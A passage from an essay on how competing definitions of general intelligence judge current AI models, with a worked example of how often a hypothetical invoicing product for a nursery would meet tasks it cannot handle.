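More testing wouldn't remove these differences, because the accounts use different criteria for intelligence. Aguilera Briones makes the same point about real systems. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked the claim that current models are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning new skills did not, and the economic definitions required evidence about whether the models were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the details are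 open to argument, but the definitions measure different things regardless of how he scored them.

He also notes that whoever defines general intelligence decides when a company may announce that it has arrived, which can affect the company's value and the rules it has to follow. The definition can therefore matter a good deal to investors and regulators, but it doesn't change what the system can do.

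People who disagree about the word "intelligent" can still work out together what the product would fail to do, because that is a factual question. It would fail at jobs that nobody had listed, and after a year of trying it would be no better at them. It would also fail at some of the listed jobs, because familiar work sometimes includes unfamiliar steps. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being one the company prepared for, the product will get through only about 36% of 20-step jobs without meeting a step it can't do.

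A real network's abilities wouldn't stop exactly at the tasks on a list. A product that keeps invoices for a nursery can probably keep them for a florist, so the company would have to find out by experiment how far each skill extends. It would also need to know whether the product can detect when a task is beyond its abilities. In an unfamiliar greenhouse, a product that stops and asks for help may lose a day's work, while one that carries on confidently may lose the crop. None of the accounts in the table distinguishes between these two products, although this difference would matter most to the nursery owner.
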